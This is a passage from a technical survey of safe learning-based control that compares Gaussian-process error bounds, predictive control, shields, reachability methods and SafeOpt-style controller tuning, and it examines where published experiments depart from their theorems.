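If the noise distribution is known, learning f can give a much stronger safety guarantee. For example, if an engineer has learned f for LUCID's linear system to within 0.1 at every state, using a kernel whose RKHS contains linear functions, the barrier V(x) = (x/0.9)¹⁰ has eta = 0.0028 and c = 0.00011 even for the worst error. This guarantees safety for 15 steps with probability 0.995. An error of 0.1 in f has little effect because V is nearly flat around the origin and the system keeps contracting towards it. The same error in the expected value of V adds 0.1 to c, which reduces the guaranteed probability to zero within ten steps.

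## Safe control and exploration with a learned model

A controller that plans 20 steps ahead applies its learned model 20 times, each time after the first to a state that the model predicted. A safety guarantee for the plan therefore needs a bound on the accumulated error.

Let z(t) be the predicted state and x(t) the real one, with the same starting point and the same inputs. Adding and subtracting f at the predicted state gives

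‖x(t+1) − z(t+1)‖ ≤ ‖f(x(t)) − f(z(t))‖ + ‖f(z(t)) − mu(z(t))‖ ≤ L‖x(t) − z(t)‖ + epsilon,

where L limits how strongly f magnifies a difference between two states. After T steps the deviation is at most

epsilon (L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

For epsilon = 0.01 and L = 1.2, this is 0.26 after 10 steps and 1.87 after 20. Better data help surprisingly little, because halving epsilon delays any given deviation by less than four steps.

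The engineer also has to know L. A norm bound B gives a value for it, which is L = B for the squared exponential kernel with s = ℓ = 1, but even B = 2 would multiply the one-step error by about a million over 20 steps. Alternatively, the engineer can add and subtract mu at the real state, which makes L a Lipschitz constant of mu. The engineer can compute this constant, but the error bound must then hold at every state the real system might visit, not only along the predicted path.

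### What feedback changes

The formula assumes that the controller fixes its inputs in advance. Suppose instead that the controller corrects each planned input by −0.4 times the current deviation, in the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + d(x(t)), where the model error d never exceeds 0.01. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 0.8 before adding the new error.

| Steps | Largest deviation, fixed inputs | Largest deviation, with feedback |
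|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.074 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.049 |

With feedback, the deviation never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05. The planner has to keep the planned states 0.05 inside their limits, and the planned inputs 0.02 inside theirs because the feedback correction can use that much. Engineers call this constraint tightening.

Trajectory tracking depends on the same balance. Yago Nieto, Anahory Simoes and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-quaternion learning control for autonomous vehicle trajectory tracking with safety guarantees*, consider vehicles that accept velocity commands directly, as many drones do. A Gaussian process learns the unknown disturbances during flight, and the controller compensates for them. In the simplest case, if the remaining velocity error is at most 0.1 metres per second and the feedback removes deviations at a rate of 2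 per second, the position error settles at 0.1/2 = 0.05 metres or less. Yago Nieto and colleagues prove a probabilistic bound of this kind for position and orientation together. Their proof assumes a bound on the Gaussian process error, which an RKHS theorem or a Gaussian process prior could supply. In simulation, the controller coped with magnetic disturbances that corrupt the compass and push the vehicle off its altitude. Because the bound describes where the error settles, it guarantees that a drone will avoid a wall only if the reference path stays at least that far from the wall and the drone starts close to the path.

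*Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* avoids long predictions by learning the inverse of f, a function that gives the input needed to produce a desired next output. The controller picks its targets from outputs in the recorded data, because near a recorded situation the learned input is close to one that has already worked. The method assumes that the inverse lies in an RKHS and has a known norm bound, and it needs exact measurements and known Lipschitz constants for both f and the inverse. The engineer can check a condition on the data set before switching the controller on. If the condition holds, the output ends up within a chosen distance of zero and stays there. The theorem doesn't bound the output before then, and the tests were simulations.

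### Predictive control with a fallback

Model predictive control computes the best inputs for the next T steps, applies the first and then plans again. In 2018, Torsten Koller and colleagues made it safe for partly unknown dynamics by enclosing the possible states at each step in an ellipsoid. They assumed a known bound on the RKHS norm of the unknown part. To move an ellipsoid forward one step, the method linearises the model around the ellipsoid's centre, adds margins for the linearisation error and the model error bound beta sigma, and encloses the result in a new ellipsoid.

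This chain of ellipsoids, called a tube, can be much wider than the set of states the system can reach. Error bounds for separate components form a box, and the smallest ellipsoid around a box with m dimensions has half-axes √m times as long as the box's half-widths. This factor is 1.4 for two dimensions and 3.5 for a quadrotor's twelve, and the enlargement recurs at every step.

The whole tube must avoid the forbidden states, and its last ellipsoid must lie in a terminal set, where a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the planner later finds no new plan that meets these conditions, the controller carries out the rest of the previous plan and then switches to the backup. Because the error bound is uniform, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − delta however long it runs.

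The fallback keeps the system safe, but it does not ensure progress. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* argues that step-by-step ellipsoids may be too conservative to use and that they lack recursive feasibility, the property that once a planner has found a valid plan, it will find another at every later step.

### Sampling whole functions

Part of the conservatism comes from treating the model error as if it could change arbitrarily from one step to the next. An example is the system x(t+1) = −x(t) + u(t) + c, where c is an unknown constant between −0.01 and 0.01. The deviation caused by c alternates between c and zero, so it never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, but a step-by-step bound adds 0.01 each time and reaches 0.10 after ten steps. Simulating the system for each fixed value of c would give the tighter bound.

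The finite-sample method does the same with functions. It draws N functions from the Gaussian process posterior, simulates the system under each, and looks for inputs that are safe for all of them. To be sure that one of the sampled functions lies within a distance ρ of the true f everywhere, with probability at least 1 − delta, the number of samples must satisfy

N ≥ ln(delta/2) / ln(1 − exp(−C − φ(ρ))).

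Here exp(−φ(ρ)) is the probability that a function drawn from the prior stays within ρ of zero everywhere. C accounts for the distance between f and mu, and the engineer can compute it from B, the data and the theoretical beta. The method uses random functions but still makes the standard RKHS assumption about the true function f. The sampled functions are slightly too rough to belong to the RKHS, but this is not a problem because they only have to come close to f.

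The exponential makes N grow quickly with C + φ(ρ). For delta = 0.05, N is 546 if C + φ(ρ) is 5, about 81,000 if it is 10, and 1.8 billion if it is 20. A finer tolerance raises φ(ρ). For a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and the pendulum's three inputs, halving ρ quadruples the known upper bound on φ(ρ).

The remaining error ρ still grows over several steps, as do disturbances, so the method surrounds each simulated trajectory with a tube. For L = 1.2, an error of ρ = 0.001 contributes 0.19 after 20 steps, while an error of 0.01 would contribute 1.87. If the disturbances are bounded, the union of these tubes contains the real trajectory at all times with the chosen probability. While the system runs, the controller discards sampled functions that are inconsistent with new observations, which makes it possible to prove recursive feasibility as well as safety and stability. The paper demonstrates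 the method in simulations of a car and a pendulum.

### A region of attraction that grows with data

The methods described so far work toward a given objective, using a model that may stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, a program improves a policy, the rule that chooses inputs, by trial and error. In 2017, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues proposed a way to improve a policy this way without leaving a region from which the system is certain to recover.

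Their certificate is a Lyapunov function, a measure V(x) of how far the system is from its target that must fall at every step. If V falls from every state in the set where V(x) ≤ c, a system that starts in this set never leaves it, and the set is part of what engineers call the region of attraction. With a learned model, V must fall for every next state the error bound permits. The program checks this on a fine grid, with an extra margin for the gaps between grid points, and searches for the largest c that passes.

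Suppose that under the current policy mu(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x³ and V(x) = |x|. If the model were exact, the system would return to zero from any state with |x| < 1. With an error of up to epsilon, the worst next value has to be smaller than |x|, which requires

|x| − |x|³ > 2 epsilon.

For epsilon = 0.2, no state satisfies the condition, because its left-hand side never exceeds 0.385. For epsilon = 0.1, the certified region extends to about 0.88, and the system settles within 0.21 of zero. For epsilon = 0.02, the region extends to about 0.98, and the system settles within 0.04 of zero.

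To shrink epsilon, the program next measures the state and input with the largest sigma among those guaranteed to lead back into the certified region. Because the kernel correlates the model's values at neighbouring states, a measurement near the region's edge also reduces sigma just outside it, so the region can grow. SafeOpt expands a set of certified controller parameters on the same principle.

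Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum. The initial model assumed too low a mass and no friction, and the policy was a small neural network. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably, the policy performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen over. But they set beta to 2 in the code because the theoretical value made learning too slow. They acknowledge that with this value the error bound holds with high probability at each state separately, instead of at all states together. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiment, and the absence of falls is evidence only about this simulated pendulum.

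### Why exploration needs stronger bounds and may stall

Exploration makes the data depend on earlier noise in two ways. The robot chooses where to measure based on past results, and after each measurement it decides whether a state now counts as safe. An ordinary 95% interval is not reliable under these conditions. If the robot recomputes such an interval after each of 100 readings at one state, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 37%. A robot that acts as soon as an interval indicates safety will sometimes act on a wrong one.

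The self-normalised bounds permit both kinds of choice, but they are somewhat wider than the ordinary interval. In the earlier example with 100 readings and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the determinant bound is 0.049, while the ordinary interval extends 0.020 to each side. The split bounds are often narrower but require inputs fixed in advance, so an exploring robot has to use a self-normalised or a deterministic bound.

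A loose bound can stop exploration, because the robot may only measure where the bound already certifies safety. Suppose the robot takes an exact measurement at the edge of the certified region, with s = ℓ = 1, and V is certain to fall at a nearby state if the error there is below 0.05. The noise-free bound grows by roughly B times the distance from the measurement, so the measurement certifies states up to 0.025 away if B = 2 but only 0.0025 away if B = 20. With B = 20, the engineer cannot certify even the next point on a grid with a spacing of 0.01. Measurements further inside the region increase these distances somewhat, and noise reduces them.

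More data does not always restart a stalled search. Worst-case noise does not average out, so in the example with V(x) = |x|, a deterministic bound with w = 0.2 would prevent any certificate no matter how many readings the robot took.

### Sampling-based safe reinforcement learning

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use sampled functions to choose policies. They assume a known bound on the RKHS norm of the difference between f and a prior model. They require the expected total cost over an episode of T steps to stay within a limit. This is a weaker notion of safety than in the methods above, because a policy can meet the limit and still occasionally enter a forbidden state.

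The algorithm draws M functions from the prior. Before each episode, it clips them so that they lie within the error bounds from all earlier episodes. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward under two constraints:

- The expected cost stays below a tightened limit on every one of the M functions.
- The sigma values along the predicted trajectory add up to at least a given threshold, so that the episode yields new information.

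Many earlier methods add an exploration bonus to the reward, and the size of the bonus needs careful tuning. Here the second constraint has no effect when the policy that looks best is already informative enough. Once no safe policy can reach the threshold, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the best safe policy it can find.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy used in every episode stays within the cost limit on the real system. The engineer must start with a policy that is safe for every function within B√k(x, x) of the prior model. The final policy is nearly optimal among those the algorithm can reach through a continuous series of safe policies, but the algorithm cannot reach a better policy if unsafe policies separate it from the starting one.

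These guarantees require far more samples than anyone can simulate. For a system with m state components, M must be at least

ln(delta) / ln(1 − exp(−m(B²/2 + φ(ρ)))),

so that one function lies within ρ of f. With m = 2, B = 5 and delta = 0.05, this exceeds 200 billion even if φ(ρ) were zero. The cost limit also has to be tightened by ρ√m T² times the largest cost per step, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For 100 steps, a largest cost of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, keeping this margin down to 1 out of a possible total cost of 100 requires ρ to be about seven millionths.

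A loose error bound slows exploration, because the proof's limit on the number of episodes grows roughly as the fourth power of beta. Doubling beta can raise the limit sixteenfold. The limit is finite only if the cube of the information gain grows more slowly than the number of readings. By the best known growth rates, a Matérn kernel meets this condition if its smoothness ν exceeds the number of inputs. The pendulum has three inputs, which excludes the popular choices of 3/2 and 5/2 for ν.

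Vignola and colleagues tested the Gaussian process version in simulation on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The costs depended on angular velocity and cart position. In five runs per task, the algorithm stayed within the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked the cost only on mu exceeded the limit in both tasks.

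The code differed from the theory. It used 30 samples, which for two state components would suffice only for B below about 1.5. In the main experiments it drew the model error afresh at every step instead of following whole functions, so it lost the property that makes function sampling less conservative and more faithful. The exploration threshold was a tuned constant. In a comparison of sampling schemes, the scheme from the theorem, also with 30 samples, produced no violations. Redrawing whole functions from the posterior before each episode led to small violations on the cart task.

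They also ran a hardware experiment with a remote-controlled race car, which received commands 60 times per second and had to drive around an obstacle made of tyres. Five neural networks replaced the Gaussian process, so the theorems do not apply and the experiment does not test any RKHS bound. The car started with a model trained on 25,000 real transitions from a safe but suboptimal policy, then learned for 75 episodes, in three separate runs. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15 that allowed light contact with the tyres. The car stayed within the limit and improved its reward, while a version that used only the average prediction of the cost incurred higher costs during training. This is good evidence that checking several plausible models helps on a real machine.

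### Shields

A shield overrides a learning policy only when safety is at stake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* describes a shield that predicts, before every step, what would happen if the policy acted once and a backup controller then took over. If the predicted state ellipsoids avoid all forbidden states and end in a set where the backup is known to keep the system safe, the shield applies the policy's input. Otherwise, the backup acts, which is safe because the previous check certified its recovery. By contrast, KBSE, by Majumdar and colleagues, corrects actions only after the system has become unsafe.

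The policy can be any neural network, since the proof concerns only the backup. If each check fails with probability at most 0.0001, an episode of 200 steps is safe with probability at least 0.98. The theorem assumes that the error bound is correct, which the paper justifies with either an RKHS norm bound or a Gaussian process prior with a Lipschitz constant. The theorem also assumes that the state distribution stays close to normal as the prediction runs forward, but the paper's statistical tests rejected this for many of the later steps in the obstacle tasks.

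All the experiments were simulations, with five runs per task and usually 1,000 data points in the model. The table compares the shield with the higher-scoring of two common algorithms that limit violations only on average.

| Task | State variables | Reward with shield | Safe episodes with shield | Reward without | Safe episodes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, with a target | 4 | 30.7 | 100% | 171.0 | 81.1% |
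| Mountain car | 2 | 91.3 | 100% | 73.2 | 88.4% |
| One obstacle | 4 | 22.9 | 100% | 34.2 | 0% |
| Two obstacles | 4 | 15.5 | 100% | 33.4 | 0% |
| Hopping robot | 11 | 1,000 | 100% | 1,005 | 97.6% |

These figures describe the end of training. Violations occurred early on, while the model was still inaccurate, although the paper also aims for safety during learning. On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot earned its 1,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. The backup could stabilise the robot only in a tiny region, and the evidence for that region came from random simulations, not a proof.

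The code scaled the ellipsoids by 3.82 instead of a theoretical beta. This value comes from the one-dimensional normal distribution, where it gives a probability of 99.99%. An ellipsoid of that size contains a four-dimensional normal vector with probability 99.4%, but an eleven-dimensional one with probability of only about 80%. The one-dimensional probability applies to a limit on a single variable, but a recovery must respect all limits at every step, and the calculation does not divide the allowed failure probability among them. The published lower bounds of 0.90 to 0.99 therefore do not follow from the settings, even if the model error is normally distributed.

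Speed is another obstacle to using this shield on a machine. A check with 20 recovery steps took 1.65 seconds for the cart and pole, which in reality needs a new input every few hundredths of a second. Checking by random simulation was slower still: 5,000 samples took 36 seconds, and a guarantee at the 0.0001 level would need about 46,000.

### Computing the safe set itself

A shield that relies on a simple backup controller may intervene long before it has to. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes the set of all states from which some choice of inputs keeps the system safe. It does so through a value function V(x, t), the smallest safety margin over the remaining time if the controller does its best. The dynamics enter the calculation only through the Hamiltonian,

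H(x, p) = max over u of pᵀf(x, u),

where p is the gradient of V. This is the fastest rate at which the controller can increase V.

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, replace the unknown f with the worst velocity in an ellipsoid around the prediction:

max over u of [ pᵀmu(x, u) − beta √(pᵀΣ(x, u)p) ].

Σ(x, u) is the posterior covariance of the velocity components. If the ellipsoid contains the true velocity at every state and input, this expression never exceeds H, and the computed set lies inside the true safe set. Beta could come from any uniform error bound, including one based on an RKHS norm. Oh and colleagues instead make the Bayesian assumption that f is a draw from the Gaussian process, and they need noise-free measurements.

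Beta is computed in two ways, analytically and by sampling. The analytic value holds for the whole continuous region. The sampled value uses 1,000 functions drawn from the posterior. For each function, the program finds the largest distance from mu on the grid, measured in units of the ellipsoid. It then chooses a beta that this distance would exceed in only a share delta of draws. In the first test, with delta = 0.1, the analytic value is 6.45 and the sampled value is 4.73.

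Both tests were simulations with two state variables. In the first, f was drawn from the prior, and the program had 100 measurements. The sampled beta recovered between 68% and 79% of the true safe set, depending on delta, compared with 51% for an earlier method that uses a Lipschitz constant. The analytic beta did worse at high confidence, recovering 49% for delta = 0.001. In the second test, f was a random polynomial, and the program had 50 measurements. The squared exponential kernel recovered 92% of the safe set, a Matérn kernel 57%, and the Lipschitz method 11%.

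In the polynomial test, the safe set was inside the true one for every kernel, but the theorem does not explain this. The polynomial is not a draw from the assumed process, and it has no finite norm under the squared exponential kernel. The sampled beta also came from 10,000 random state-input pairs, whereas the theorem requires all 100 million pairs on the solver's grid. Covering them all would be hard even with two state variables.

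## Safe tuning of controller parameters

Many machines have a controller with a few adjustable numbers, such as the gains that determine how strongly the pendulum's motor reacts to an error in angle or velocity. An engineer can tune these numbers without learning the dynamics, by running the machine with one setting, scoring the result and choosing the next setting. In this section, f(x) is the performance of the controller with setting x. Evaluating f means running the real machine, and a bad setting can break it. The engineer therefore chooses a safety threshold h and may only try settings with f(x) ≥ h.

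For the pendulum, f(x) could be the average, over 30-second trials, of the smallest gap between the angle and the forbidden range, with h = 0. This gap varies from trial to trial because of gusts of wind.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

The best-known algorithm for this task is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It requires a norm bound B, a Lipschitz constant L for f, and an initial safe set containing at least one setting that the engineer knows to be safe. The possible settings form a grid, and each round has four steps:

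1. Fit a Gaussian process to all results so far and compute the interval mu(x) ± beta sigma(x) for every setting. Intersect it with the intervals from earlier rounds, and call the ends of the result l(x) and u(x).
2. Add to the safe set every setting x' for which some x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L‖x − x'‖ ≥ h.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best, meaning that u(x) is at least the highest l in the set. Also find those that might enlarge the set, meaning that u(x) − L‖x − x'‖ ≥ h for some x' outside it.
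4. Among all these candidates, try the one with the widest interval.

Suppose the pendulum's controller has one gain, L = 2, and the engineer starts at a gain of 1.0. After the first trial, the interval for f(1.0) runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Because the gap can shrink by at most 2 per unit of gain, all gains within 0.25 of the start are safe. At 1.2 the interval is wider, say from 0.1 to 0.9. If the true value there were 0.9, gains up to 1.65 would be safe, so 1.2 is a good candidate for the next trial. If that trial raises the lower end of the interval to 0.6, the safe set extends to a gain of 1.5.

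Only the first two steps affect safety. If every interval contains f(x) and L is large enough, every setting added to the safe set is safe. With a valid beta from a uniform bound, the whole tuning run is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − delta.

### Fixing beta by hand

Fiedler and colleagues knew of no SafeOpt implementation that computed a valid beta. Published versions fixed beta at 2, 3 or 4. To see how often beta = 2 fails, they generated 100 random functions of norm 10 from a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 readings with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the function left the beta = 2 band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

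The average does not describe a typical function. The reported standard deviation is not far below 4,453, the value it would have if some functions always broke the bound and the others never did. This may be because, in the printed set-up, the readings came only from inputs between 0 and 1, while the check covered inputs from −2 to 2. At inputs far from every reading, mu is 0 and sigma is 1 (for a kernel with s = 1), so the band runs from −2 to 2. A function that exceeds 2 there breaks the bound in every data set, whatever the noise. A function of norm 10 can reach 10, so a valid beta for this test would have to be at least 10.

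A bound that fails at some settings causes harm only if SafeOpt relies on it there, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt. For one function, they set the safety threshold h to the mean of the function's values minus 0.2 standard deviations, and computed the Lipschitz constant L from the true function with a 10% margin. In 2,862 of 10,000 runs with beta = 2 (28.62%), SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting. This is the highest rate among the 100 functions in their summary table, where the average is 3.95%.

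These results prove that beta = 2 can be dangerous even when the kernel and L are correct, but they do not give a failure rate for real controllers. The functions were random and came from one kernel, and their norm was five times the chosen beta. The threshold was also demanding, because it would make about 42% of all settings unsafe if the values of f were normally distributed. A run counted as a violation even if the worst setting fell only slightly below h.

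### A valid beta needs a valid B

The first remedy, Real-beta-SafeOpt, leaves the algorithm unchanged but computes beta from B and the determinant of the kernel matrix. The table compares it with setting beta = 2 and with LoSBO, the second remedy. Each row covers 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function and delta = 0.01 where it applies. Final performance is how far the algorithm got from the threshold toward the maximum, as a share of the full distance.

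| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Computed beta, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Computed beta, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Computed beta, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

With the correct B, a million runs produced no violations, although delta = 0.01 would have allowed about 10,000. However, nearly a third of the runs never started because the band was too wide to certify any useful trial. Doubling B more than doubled that share, so an engineer cannot simply choose a very large B to be safe.

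The guarantee has to hold for each fixed function, so an average failure rate over many functions cannot confirm it. In the row for B = 2.5, the average failure rate is 0.86%, below the promised 1%, but on the worst function the bound failed in 1,338 of 10,000 runs. This matters in practice because the owner of a machine has only one function and does not know whether it resembles the average or the worst.

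A wrong kernel is also dangerous. In a test with Matérn kernels, Fiedler and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct norm but a length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, since the worst function's rate cannot be lower than the average, but both far exceed 1%.

Newer work still relies on a known B. For example, *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) assumes one for every agent and every round.

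### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

SafeOpt already needs L. LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, uses L and a hard limit E on the noise as its only safety assumptions. After a trial at xₜ with result yₜ, it adds every setting x that satisfies

yₜ − E − L‖x − xₜ‖ ≥ h.

The Lipschitz bound described earlier guarantees that all these settings are safe, with no probability of failure. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, but a wrong kernel or a small beta can only slow the search. Fiedler and colleagues could use beta = 2 in LoSBO without risking safety, and LoSBO outperformed Real-beta-SafeOpt on all three classes of functions they tested.

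In the experiments, LoSBO used an L computed from the true function, just as Real-beta-SafeOpt used the true norm. LoSBO also has not been proven to explore well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it does not in some pathological cases. It certifies settings from single results, so repeating a trial does not average out the noise.

E also determines what "safe" means. A result below h may be a false alarm if the noise comes from a sensor. If the noise comes from wind, the pendulum actually entered the forbidden range in that trial, even though the average f(x) is above h. Setting E to twice the noise limit prevents both problems, because every certified setting then has f(x) above h by at least the noise limit. Fiedler and colleagues used this larger value in their tests.

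Grids become impractical beyond about three parameters. Apart from the initial set, LoSBO's safe set is a union of balls around the settings already tried, so a variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches inside each ball without a grid. It did slightly worse than LoSBO in one dimension but can handle functions with up to ten inputs.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests taking L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating it on the machine would require testing settings that have not been certified as safe.

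### The reply: estimating B during tuning

Tokmak and colleagues objected in 2024 that engineers usually know neither L nor the noise limit. In a 2025 paper they used the system x(t+1) = a x(t) to illustrate how sharply performance can change with the parameter a. The state returns to zero when a is slightly below 1 and grows without limit when a is slightly above 1. Starting from x = 1, the distance from zero after 1,000 steps is 0.00004 for a = 0.99 and about 21,000 for a = 1.01. A Lipschitz constant that covers both values would have to exceed one million.

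LoSBO can use a smaller L. Between a safe setting and an unsafe one, a continuous f must first fall to h, so L only has to limit the slope where f is at or above h. If the final distance may be at most 0.1, the slope there is at most about 100. But the engineer has to justify even this smaller number, and it would allow steps of no more than 0.001.

Tokmak and colleagues instead keep the RKHS bound and estimate B from random functions that fit the data. Their first algorithm, PACSBO, had no safety proof. In one test with a true norm of 2, SafeOpt and PACSBO both started from overly optimistic assumptions. SafeOpt, with B = 0.4, tried unsafe settings, while PACSBO stayed safe. The random functions were too smooth for the theorem to give useful protection, so PACSBO's safety depended on a neural network that predicts norms from the data.

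The 2025 algorithm recomputes B in every round, both for the whole domain and on small cubes around earlier trials. It replaces L with a limit on changes in f derived from B. On a function of norm 5, it found the maximum without violating the threshold. SafeOpt violated the threshold with B = 1, and with B = 25 it did not reach the maximum in the available trials.

Tokmak and colleagues then tuned six simulated systems, from a pole on a cart to a four-legged robot. They trained a controller in one simulator, changed the simulated world (for example, by adding wind to a lunar lander), and then tuned a constant correction to each motor command. Their algorithm improved the reward in all six systems without violating the threshold. SafeOpt with a small B often violated it, which for the lander meant a crash. With a large B, SafeOpt usually explored little or stopped early. In the systems with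 six and eight parameters, even a small B hardly helped SafeOpt explore, because its grid was too coarse. The new algorithm's advantage there is partly due to its smaller grids on the cubes.

The published guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, and not only because of the 89% probability and the Bayesian assumption already mentioned. The proof keeps the smallest estimate of B so far, and each new estimate may fall below the true norm. A 90% guarantee for each round therefore does not, by itself, give 90% for the smallest of 30 estimates over a whole run.

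Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do not use the norm. They generate random functions that fit the data and use the highest and lowest values at each setting as the band. In an example with 1,000 settings, a standard theorem required 21,338 random functions, while a method that first checks how many of them determine the band required 674. This approach can handle functions with jumps, but it again assumes that f is drawn from the same distribution as the random functions. The safety theorem covers one round at a time, with a failure probability of 0.1 in the experiments. Over 20 rounds, these probabilities add up to 2, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the whole run.

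In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) handle unusual noise by deriving a noise bound from random samples. The method also works for heavy-tailed noise, and they tested it on a simulated robot arm.

### What success on real robots can establish

Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors, rotary drives, legged robots and a Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, report that most applications still fix beta at a value such as 2 or 3. They consider the resulting "cautious" behaviour useful even though fixing beta often voids the guarantee.

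A fixed beta may be valid by luck. Suppose f has norm 1 under the chosen kernel, with s = 1, R = 0.01, lambda = 0.01 and delta = 0.01. The valid beta for 20 readings is then at most about 2.0, so beta = 2 is about as safe as the theorem requires. But nobody can tell that the norm is 1 and not 10 without knowing f.

Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alexander Wischnewski and colleagues that reported safety violations caused by wrong kernel parameters. Many later studies fixed these parameters in advance, often choosing a Matérn kernel with a short length scale, but it is not always clear how to choose suitable values for an unknown function.

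Tokmak and colleagues tuned two controller gains for a Furuta pendulum with each of their algorithms except the one for unusual noise. The runs had 15, 30 and 20 trials, and none caused a violation. The runs show that the algorithms work on hardware, with real noise and delays, and can improve a controller, but they give little evidence of how rare violations are. Even on the worst function in the test by Fiedler and colleagues, 71% of the runs with beta = 2 had no violations, so a single run of an unsafe method will probably have none either.

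Running more trials within a run does not solve this, because all the trials depend on the same kernel, the same B and the same machine. After ten complete tuning runs without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability per run is still 26%. Showing that this probability is below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 runs without a violation, and the result applies only to that machine and starting procedure.

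An engineer might also adjust beta over several attempts until the violations stop. Fiedler and colleagues point out that this differs from SafeOpt, which has to be safe from the first trial. Such trial and error suits a robot that can fall over without damage, and for such robots they recommend methods that allow for some crashes and learn from them.
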